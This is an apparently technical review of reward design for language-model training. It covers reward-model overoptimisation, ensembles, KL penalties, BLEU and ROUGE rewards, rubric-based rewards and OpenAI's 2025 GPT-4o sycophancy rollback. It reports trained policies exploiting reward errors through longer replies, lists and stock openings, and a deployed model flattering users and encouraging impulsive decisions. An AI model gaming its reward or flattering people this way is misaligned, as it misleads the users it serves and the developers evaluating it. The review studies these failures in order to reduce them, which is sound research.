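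GPT-4's labels did not reproduce the fall, although they agreed with people's labels more closely than those of the simulated annotators that did. GPT-4 was more consistent than people were. A single human label disagreed with the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels made the reward model worse and so easier to exploit, and they reproduced the fall by mixing 13 simulated annotators and adding random errors. Gao and colleagues used perfectly consistent labels, so a reward model fitted to the same number of human labels might reach its peak sooner.

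### Combining several reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, a response that one scores too highly may not get an inflated score from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a set-up like Gao's, with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate human disagreement. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagreed.

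With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, using the ensemble's lowest score and penalising disagreement among its models both prevented overoptimisation. Averaging the scores didn't, because one badly mistaken model can still raise the average. The ensembles also improved the final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model. With PPO, the ensembles reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that it lost much of the gain.

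Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found less reason for optimism in *Helping or Herding?*, where they fitted reward models to real human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and made five reward models from each. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of the same 16 responses was best, so the labels left much of the reward models' behaviour undetermined.

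Ensembles of reward models worked best when their members started from different pretrained models. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n sampling with one reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. An ensemble built from a single pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and one built from five pretrained models raised it to 90%. But pretraining five models is expensive, and few developers would do it just to build a reward model.

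Even these ensembles failed when all their members shared a mistake. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot replies in the human data. After the policy was trained on the ensemble's average score, about half of its replies were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the posts. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. A policy trained this way might write "Mill Road bridge will close to cars", which is true but omits the eleven weeks.

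Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding more models doesn't solve this. If each of J reward models has an error variance of v, and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score's error is

v(1/J + (1 − 1/J)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6v, and a thousand would still leave about 0.5v. In one test on real reward models, an ensemble of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models.

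Disagreement between the models can't reveal errors they share. If every model overrates lists by one point, their scores look the same as they would if lists really were one point better. Only outside evidence, such as fresh human judgements, can tell these cases apart. For the same reason, the disagreement penalty lowers a response's score when the models rate it differently, but not when they all overrate it by the same amount.

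Afrin and Shihab also ran a test on 120 school maths problems, using best-of-32 sampling. An ensemble of five reward models clearly reduced the gap between score and quality compared with single models, but raised the share of correct answers by only 2.8 percentage points. Only 3% of the policy's answers were correct, so the benefit could differ for a stronger policy. No other way of combining the scores selected significantly more correct answers than averaging them.

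### Limiting the KL divergence

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping training early would. Policies with the same KL divergence had the same gold reward, whether or not they were trained with a penalty. The penalty prevented the policy from going past the peak in gold reward but didn't raise that peak. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and Coste and colleagues benefited from combining a small penalty with an ensemble.

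A developer also has to know where to set the limit. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for the sampling methods it covers, the true reward has at most one peak as n increases. Its method for stopping at the peak needs some measurements of the true reward, so for an open-ended task a developer would still have to collect human judgements. Another option is to make the score pessimistic. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school maths problems rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-n sampling, but kept improving with a pessimistic score.

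A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose one response in a million triggers a fault that gives it a score of a million. A policy that writes such a response once in a thousand times has a KL divergence of only about 0.006, because its other responses are unchanged. The penalty is therefore tiny, but the average score rises by about 1,000 even though the text is no better.

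Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are not rare enough, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, but are no better than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes quality rise without limit. This agrees with the noise example at the start of the section, where the errors were normal and therefore light-tailed.

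Two open reward models seemed to be light-tailed when they were tested. A direct search also looked for token sequences with very high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Huge errors therefore don't seem to be the usual problem. Independence is the less plausible assumption, since reward models tend to overrate particular kinds of text, such as long answers and lists. A KL limit slows the policy's move toward such text but doesn't correct the score.

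### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to roll the update back because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already combined several reward signals, and it believes the update's changes together weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

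OpenAI's usual checks missed the model's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured it. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's explanation, given within days, was an early assessment, and it did not publish a comparison that isolated the effect of the ratings. But the case illustrates a kind of overoptimisation that the studies with gold models leave out, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Those studies treat the gold model's labels as correct by definition, so all the errors come from the proxy. OpenAI's labels came from real users of a product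 with 500 million weekly users, and part of the problem was what those users rewarded, which collecting more thumbs-ups would not have corrected.

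## Learned and handcrafted rewards compared in training

In a fair test of the two kinds of reward, only the reward differs. Both policies start from the same model and train on the same prompts with the same optimiser. Training should stop when each policy performs best, because training past the peak makes any reward look bad. The people who compare the final texts should not have labelled the training data. A reward model learns its annotators' habits, such as a liking for longer summaries, along with their judgement, and the same annotators will then approve of the result. A language model judge causes a similar problem if it shares the reward model's biases.

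The comparisons described so far fall well short of this. Böhm and colleagues applied a length rule to only one of their two versions of a summariser. In Ziegler's story experiment, the sentiment classifier that performed worse than human labels was trained on product reviews. Several larger experiments come closer.

### OpenAI's Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 2020. They began with about three million Reddit posts with the poster's own summary, and kept 123,169 whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. They trained GPT-3-style models to imitate these summaries, and used the trained models as starting policies.

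They then collected 64,832 comparisons in batches and trained four successive reward models, each on all the comparisons collected by that point. The first used about 11,000 comparisons and the fourth used the full set. Later batches included summaries by policies trained on the earlier reward models. Annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

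People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with a reward model learned from human feedback to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained the same way did better still, and 45% of its summaries got the top score of 7 for overall quality, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size.

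Part of the trained policies' advantage came from length. They learned to write close to the 48-token limit, and people tended to prefer longer summaries because they covered more of the post. To correct for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from which policies wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected preference between summaries of equal length. The correction lowered the trained policies' preference rates by about five percentage points, and the larger policy still beat the posters' summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the larger policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

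These results are strong evidence for human feedback, but they compare it with imitating Reddit users' summaries, not with a handcrafted reward. Annotators also spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, while Reddit users had written the imitated ones quickly. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair baseline would have required annotators to spend the same number of hours writing good summaries to imitate, which the team could not afford.

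### ROUGE against the reward model

The same study includes a smaller experiment that tests a handcrafted reward. The 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of each post, and the researchers kept the one with the highest ROUGE score or the highest score from one of three reward models. As the number of summaries grew, people's preference for the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than their preference for those chosen by any of the reward models, including one trained on only about three-quarters of the labels.

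The policy, posts and selection method were the same for every reward, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward. It used best-of-n sampling, which stayed closer to the starting policy than the study's PPO runs did (a KL divergence of at most 6.6, compared with 14 to 18). That probably matters little, because the researchers found that best-of-n and PPO gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward. A more serious limitation is that the judges came from the same pool of annotators whose labels trained the reward models.

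ROUGE was also at a disadvantage because its references were the posters' own summaries. A policy that maximised ROUGE perfectly would reproduce those summaries, and people already preferred the trained policies' summaries to them. The experiment shows that a reward model beats overlap with mediocre references, but overlap with excellent references could do better.

ROUGE also became less informative as the policy improved. It agreed with annotators on about 57% of pairs written by the supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs written by the policy trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance. The reward model still agreed with annotators on 62% of those pairs.

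### What the reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8. The eightfold increase from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons therefore improved accuracy by only a little over three points.

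Annotators also improved summaries with small edits, and other people compared the edited versions with the originals. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as people did (84.1%). An appendix gives slightly different figures, 83.7% and 85.6%. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The reward model was therefore more biased toward longer summaries than people were.

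In another test, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, much as summary C of the bridge story swaps cars with cyclists and pedestrians. The reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But when it compared a post's title with the same title written twice, it scored the single title higher only 58.4% of the time. It was therefore better at detecting a subtle error that annotators had probably seen than a crude one that they probably hadn't.

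### BLEU as a reward for modern models

The strongest evidence for handcrafted rewards comes from Chang and colleagues, who used BLEU as the reward to train modern language models on general instructions. They first tested how often BLEU matches human preferences, using about 900 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, each with a user's preference, and reference answers written by various language models.

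| Which reply scores higher | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| The longer one | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the largest reward model, which would make the gap even smaller. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, but it did poorly on maths, where equivalent answers can look very different. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score gave better agreement than either alone, so their errors partly differ.

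BLEU's 74.2% on Chatbot Arena pairs is far better than the 57% that ROUGE achieved on Reddit summaries. The references are one likely reason. Another is that the two replies in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different chatbots, one of which may be much better. Reinforcement learning compares several responses from the same policy, which is harder, so 74.2% probably overstates how well BLEU ranks responses during training.

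Chang and colleagues therefore trained policies as well. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, they chose the 5,000 where the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. They trained three models on these prompts with GRPO, using either BLEU or the 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reward. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results on four benchmarks of difficult requests. The table gives the averages.

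| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitating the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitating the references, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved the larger Qwen model by 89% as much as training with the reward model did, and the smaller one by 61% as much. On Llama, BLEU produced slightly more improvement than the reward model. A random reward produced little or no improvement, so BLEU was providing useful information for training. On a set of creative tasks, where relying on a single reference might be expected to do the most harm, the larger Qwen model scored 66.7 when trained with BLEU and 67.2 when trained with the reward model.

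The last two rows of the table complicate the case for BLEU. Supervised training on the same references did about as well as either reward when it ran for as many steps, which took nine passes over the data. On Llama, a single pass of supervised training gave the best result. Chang and colleagues note that supervised and reinforcement learning work too differently for any comparison to be strictly fair. But a developer who already has good references could skip the reward and lose little, at least on these benchmarks.

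Two people also compared 120 pairs of responses by the larger Qwen policies, without knowing which policy wrote which. One rated the BLEU policy's response at least as good as the reward model policy's in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second judge preferred the reward model policy's response in 47.5% of pairs, and may have preferred it more often than the BLEU policy's. Both judges had co-written the paper, although they hadn't set up the task or seen any outputs before. Their agreement was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The ratings rule out a collapse in quality like the one Paulus and colleagues saw with ROUGE, but they don't establish that the two policies are equally good.

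The BLEU policy also did well on factual accuracy. In an automatic test that checks each claim against web searches, it scored higher than the reward model's policy on two sets of questions (89.0 against 87.0, and 54.2 against 50.5) and about the same on a third. This advantage makes sense because a reference contains facts that a reward model would need to have learned already.

### Where the references come from

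How often BLEU agrees with users depends on the quality and length of its references. With references from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it agreed with users less often than choosing the longer reply did. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a very strong model, gave only 69.5% agreement, probably because they were about 4.5 times as long as the replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's references were 1.6 times as long as the replies and gave over 72% agreement.

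The source of the references also made a large difference to training. Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on the 1,000 hardest prompts with references from several sources. The model scored 34.3 before training and 44.1 after training with the reward model on the same prompts.

| Source of references | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| The original dataset | 45.3 |
| Five sources combined | 44.2 |
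| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Gemini's references were almost useless. They averaged 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512 during training, so BLEU's brevity penalty may have mainly rewarded length. Among the other sources, stronger models didn't reliably give better results. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did nearly as well as Claude.

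One objection is that using BLEU as the reward still relies indirectly on human preferences. Developers had trained Claude, o4-mini and the other chatbots on such preferences, and BLEU passes what they learned on to the new policy. On this view, the method spares one developer the cost of annotation because another has already paid for it.

The objection is partly right, but the best results came from the original dataset's references. People wrote 45% of the references in the pool the prompts came from, and chatbots such as ChatGPT wrote most of the rest. Good answers by people may therefore be enough, but no training run used only those answers, so the question remains open. Writing a good answer also takes human judgement, so even such a run would replace one kind of human input with another.

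### Repeating the comparison

Two later experiments were less favourable to overlap metrics. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared BLEU with a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model on 10,000 open-ended prompts, using references from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives averages over five instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
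|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Imitating the references | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |

BLEU trailed the reward model by about five points each time, and also trailed imitation. One likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts at random, and training with BLEU seems to require hard ones. When Chang and colleagues trained on 1,000 random prompts instead of the 1,000 hardest, their average fell from 45.3 to 40.7, and with the easiest prompts it fell to 33.4, below the untrained model. The newer reward model may also explain some of the gap.

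BLEU made the Llama model worse. Unlike the two Qwen models, it had already completed its developer's full training as an assistant. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, found the same pattern with two other fully trained assistants. They trained both with GRPO on about 29,500 prompts and changed only the reward, which was ROUGE-L, BERTScore (which compares the vectors a pretrained network computes for the words in two texts), a 3-billion-parameter reward model, or their own PrefBERT. GPT-4 then rated the responses from 1 to 5.

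| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 |
| Imitating the references | 2.57 | 2.59 |

The references were answers by Reddit users, responses by an older OpenAI model, and documents from the web. Many were probably worse than what the assistants could already write, which would explain why imitating them harmed the assistants so much. Training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore harmed the smaller assistant about as much as imitation did, but harmed the larger one much less. Chang and colleagues started from models with little or no training as assistants, which had much more to gain from their references.

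PrefBERT used the same references and still improved both assistants. It is a small network, with 150 million parameters, that predicts a quality rating from a reference and a response. Li and colleagues trained it on 19,000 ratings, while the larger reward model was trained on 80,000 comparisons. Because PrefBERT learned from ratings, it can score a response highly even if the response doesn't repeat the reference's words, and a weak reference doesn't necessarily make the policy worse. Human raters also preferred the policies trained with PrefBERT to those trained with ROUGE-L or BERTScore. They found the policies trained with the larger reward model long-winded, and the extra length may have inflated GPT-4's ratings of them.

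### Better ways to use a reference

Jiang and colleagues proposed an alternative to reward models, RLVRR, which computes rewards from a reference answer without using a neural network during training. Before training, a language model lists the key points that a good answer should cover and picks keywords for each point from the reference. The reward for a key point is the length of the longest series of keywords that appear in the same order in the response and the reference, divided by the larger of the two texts' keyword counts.

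Suppose summary A of the bridge story is the reference and one key point is who can cross. Its keywords, in order, might be "close", "cars", "open", "cyclists" and "pedestrians". The false summary C contains all five, but in the order "close", "cyclists", "pedestrians", "open", "cars". At most three follow the same order as in A, so C scores 0.6. Counting keywords regardless of order would give it 1. The division also discourages padding, since a response that matched A but mentioned "cars" a second time would score 5/6. However, the accurate paraphrase D ("Drivers must avoid Mill Road bridge...") scores zero because it contains none of the five words. Jiang and colleagues use three references for each prompt, which makes this less likely but can't prevent it.

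The language model also writes short programs that check whether a response resembles the reference in style, such as its length or use of headings. The final reward averages the content and style scores. This combined reward beat the reward model by 2.0 to 2.5 points on all three policies. The order of the keywords was essential. When the researchers rewarded the share of keywords present, in any order, the smallest policy's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8 because the policy learned to write very long responses that mentioned as many keywords as possible.

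These gains may partly reflect how the policies were evaluated. Two of the five benchmarks test compliance with explicit instructions, which suits a reward made of small checks. No people compared the policies. GPT-4.1-mini judged most of the responses, and it may score text higher when it resembles the references, which came from the related model GPT-4o-mini.

A language model acting as a judge can also use a reference directly. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave 11 models a reference and instructions on how to use it. The models' average agreement with people about which of two responses was better rose from 73.7% to 79.1%. Two earlier prompts that supplied a reference with less guidance reached 74.0% and 74.8%.

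Shi and colleagues then trained two models to imitate answers by DeepSeek-V3. Each model then judged its own new responses against those answers and was trained on these judgments with DPO. The results were about as good as DPO with ArmoRM, a reward model of similar size, and better than training with BLEU or BERTScore. But imitating DeepSeek-V3 alone had already produced better results than DPO with ArmoRM. As in Chang's experiment, much of the benefit came from the reference answers themselves.

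Some reference-based rewards mostly train the policy to imitate the reference answer. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), the policy writes out its reasoning and earns a reward based on how probable the reference answer is after that reasoning. On mathematical proofs and general instructions, rewarding the log probability only matched supervised training. In one experiment with proofs, the policy's reasoning also shrank from 474 tokens to 9, so it was learning to do little except imitate the reference answer.

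Comparing responses with a reference can also make learned rewards more robust. *Echo-N1* (2025), a study of empathetic chatbots, tested two rewards from the reward model WorldPM, its raw score and its predicted probability that a response beats a fixed reference. The policy began to exploit the raw score after about 3,000 samples and the comparison after about 4,000, so the reference only delayed exploitation. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model whose training also combined a reward model with reference responses for tasks without checkable answers.

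The reference has to suit the policy's current ability. *Writing-RL* (2025) rewarded long-form writing for beating a reference and found that weak references soon stopped being useful because the policy beat them every time. With the best available references, the policy almost never won early in training, so it had little to learn from. Training can also use an excellent reference as an extra sample. In *POLARIS* (2026), a language model scores human-written stories alongside the policy's own, and training reinforces the human stories directly. This gives the policy examples of good writing that it could not yet produce.

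### Cost, speed, inspectability and quality

For output quality, the choice between a learned and a handcrafted reward depends mainly on how good the references are compared with the policy. If the policy is a raw language model and the references are good, BLEU provides much of the improvement that a reward model would, and imitating the references may provide all of it. Once the policy writes as well as the references, rewarding overlap with them limits further improvement, while a reward model can keep improving the policy until the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

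References are cheap when a stronger model already does the task well. Chang and colleagues paid $237 for Claude's answers to 50,000 prompts and $23 for DeepSeek's. Jiang and colleagues spent about $21 on extra references, keywords and style checks for 10,000 prompts. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes good references as costly and hard to produce at scale, which can be true when people have to write them. A laboratory has no stronger model to copy if it is training the strongest model in its field, or one that writes better stories than any existing model.

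Reward models can also be cheap to reuse. All the later studies that compared a reward model with BLEU or ROUGE used one that was already public, while Stiennon and colleagues had to pay for their own annotation. Because their reward model needed no reference summaries, they could run reinforcement learning on 287,790 posts, more than twice as many as had summaries good enough to imitate.

BLEU scores responses far faster than a reward model, but this saves little training time because generating the responses and updating the policy take up most of it. Jiang and colleagues measured 122.4 seconds per training step with BLEU and 131.6 with a reward model, a saving of 7%. BLEU also uses less memory because it doesn't require loading a second network.

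Being able to inspect a reward helps in diagnosing a policy's behaviour, though this benefit is harder to measure. After training with BLEU, the smaller Qwen model began 52% of its responses with "Certainly!", which looked like a way of exploiting the reward. Chang and colleagues found the word in fewer than 1% of the references and concluded that BLEU was probably not the cause. The policy trained on the reward model began 71% of its responses with "Sure!". The reward model had no references to check, so finding out whether it favoured the word would have taken a separate experiment.

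## Written criteria as a third kind of reward

A developer who wants to inspect a reward without falling back on counting words can write down what a good response should do and have a language model check each point. Researchers call the list a rubric and the language model that applies it a judge. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every prompt its own rubric. The judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

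r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

Suppose the owner of a café on Mill Road asks how to get through the eleven weeks when the bridge is closed to cars. A rubric with these weights might score two answers as follows.

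| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that people can still cross on foot or by bicycle | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests at least two ways to attract those people | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends planning for lower takings | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Acknowledges the owner's worry | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids promising compensation the council hasn't offered | 0.9 | Yes | No |
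| **Reward** | | 2.9/3.6 = 0.81 | 2.7/3.6 = 0.75 |

The first answer scores higher because a false promise loses more points than a missing suggestion. With equal weights, the two would tie at 0.8. Neither answer has to share any words with a reference, and the developer can see why each got its score.

### Handcrafted or learned?

If a person wrote the café rubric and forgot to mention deliveries, no number of comparisons would add that criterion. A rubric written by a person is therefore a handcrafted objective with a learned part, like the sentiment classifier. Much more of the scoring depends on the learned part here, though, because the judge has to decide what counts as acknowledging a worry, which it learned to do in its own training.

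Language models write most of the rubrics that researchers use for training. Some of these rubrics count as learned rewards, so calling a reward a "rubric" describes its form but not where its standards come from. For example, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both a rubric writer and a judge to predict preferences in a set of comparisons, so more comparisons could correct either of them.

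### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) make a bold claim for rubrics in the title of their paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model used responses of varying quality to list the ways a response could fail, then turned these into weighted yes-or-no questions. The same model scored two of the policy's responses from 0 to 100 on each question, averaging 25 attempts. Short programs helped score questions that code can check, such as whether a text contains three commas.

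The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO. For comparison, they used two reward models, and the same judge without a checklist, to choose the better response.

| What chose the better response | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
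| Judge with checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Judge without checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |

The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows explicit constraints. The IFEval column uses that benchmark's strict score for whole prompts. The last two benchmarks use general requests, and their scores include a correction for style or length.

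The judge did worse without a checklist on all five benchmarks. The programs explain only part of this difference, since a version without them still scored 73.8 on FollowBench. But the title overstates the results, because the Skywork reward model did better on both sets of general requests, which are the closest of the five to open-ended writing. The checklist did best where the instructions contained a list of requirements. Scoring the responses also took about four days on eight high-end processors.

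### Rubrics for medical advice

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics in medicine and science. One of their experiments used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of the prompts, mostly with GRPO, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
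| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a language model, without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a language model, from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

A language model given a good reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians'. But much of the gain came from the reference itself. Showing it to the judge raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2.

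Having a list of criteria mattered more than computing a weighted sum over them. In the rubric rows of the table, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall rating, which generally worked better than adding up separate verdicts. In another test, removing the criteria's importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models write weak pitfalls because it is hard to anticipate a policy's mistakes. One generic rubric for all prompts did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

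Their experiments don't compare rubrics with a trained reward model, so they can't show that rubrics are better. HealthBench also scores responses with a rubric, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. A policy that had learned which responses this judge scores highly against a rubric would have an advantage on HealthBench.

### Changing one part of the reward

The strongest argument for rubrics may be that developers can correct them. Gaebler and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's public document of principles for its Claude models into 329 criteria, 89 of which they used in their experiments. Each model they planned to train scored a set of responses on every criterion and ranked the responses according to the document. The researchers then fitted weights that predicted the rankings from the scores, using no human labels.

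For one model, Gemma, the fitted reward gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the document discourages it. An ordinary reward model could have the same fault without anyone noticing, but here the sign of the weight made it visible. Increasing the penalty for sycophancy made the trained models' ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user had said they liked it.

The rubric also limited what the reward could learn from bad labels. Ordinary reward models learned a gender bias from these labels, but policies trained with the rubric reward picked up very little of it. The rubric's discrimination criterion measures whether a response treats men and women differently, but not which of them benefits, so it can't directly reward a stereotype.

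The researchers trained these policies to imitate the highest-scoring response from a fixed set instead of optimizing them directly for high scores, so training put little pressure on them to exploit the rubric. The researchers measured political lean, harmfulness and bias, so their results don't show whether rubrics produce better prose.

### Criteria from 70 comparisons

A small set of human labels can be used to write criteria instead of adjusting a network's weights. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, describe a method, Auto-Rubric, that does this without training any model:

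1. A language model reads a comparison and proposes criteria that would explain the annotator's choice.
2. A judge applies the criteria to the same two responses. If it picks the wrong one, the language model revises the criteria, up to ten times.
3. An algorithm selects criteria that differ in meaning from those it already has, so that fifty versions of "be accurate" don't fill the list.
4. The process repeats with ten more comparisons at a time until new criteria add almost nothing.
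5. A language model groups the remaining criteria under five headings.

With human comparisons from the HelpSteer3 dataset, the process stopped after 70 comparisons and about 60 criteria. The table gives the average accuracy on four benchmarks, including the two versions of *RewardBench*.

| Judge or reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no criteria | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, shown five example comparisons | 79.3% |
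| Qwen3-8B, Auto-Rubric | 84.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B version | 82.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, best Llama version | 90.9% |

Xie and colleagues point out that their judge beat a reward model trained on 26 million pairs, which they describe as using about 370,000 times less data. That ratio includes only the 70 labeled comparisons behind the rubric. The judge had already learned a great deal about good answers in its own training, and without any criteria it scored only 0.2 points below that reward model. The rubric raised its score by 2.8 points. The best reward model from the same family still scored well above the judge.

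Using GPT-4's labels instead of people's also made little difference, with an average of 84.4%. The criteria may therefore have worked mainly by getting the judge to apply standards it had already learned, and 70 human comparisons may be enough only when those standards roughly match what people want. An unusual preference, such as a newspaper's house style, would be a harder test.

Xie and colleagues also used their judge to label pairs for DPO. The resulting policy scored 57.0 on Arena-Hard after correction for style, compared with 50.3 for the policy trained with Skywork. They took the Skywork figure from Viswanathan and colleagues instead of repeating the run, so differences in set-up could explain some of the gap.

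### One set of labels, two uses

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of ways to use a small set of human labels. It studies assistants that look up information and then write a message on a user's behalf. In one case, a user asks for an email to a funder requesting a $12,500 grant, with budget figures from the organisation's bank records. GPT-5.5 wrote a good email but also included the organisation's account balance. A list of forbidden words can't reliably prevent this, since the same balance might be appropriate in an email to an accountant.

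Language models generated 1,350 such scenarios, and the researchers paired each with two possible messages. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Each annotator marked whether either message leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, chose the better message, and explained the choice in writing. Pairs of annotators agreed on 78% of preferences and 78% of leak labels. They agreed on 76% of omission labels, but omissions were so rare that this was only slightly better than chance.

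The researchers set aside 200 scenarios for testing and used the other 1,150, with about 2.5 annotations each, in two ways:

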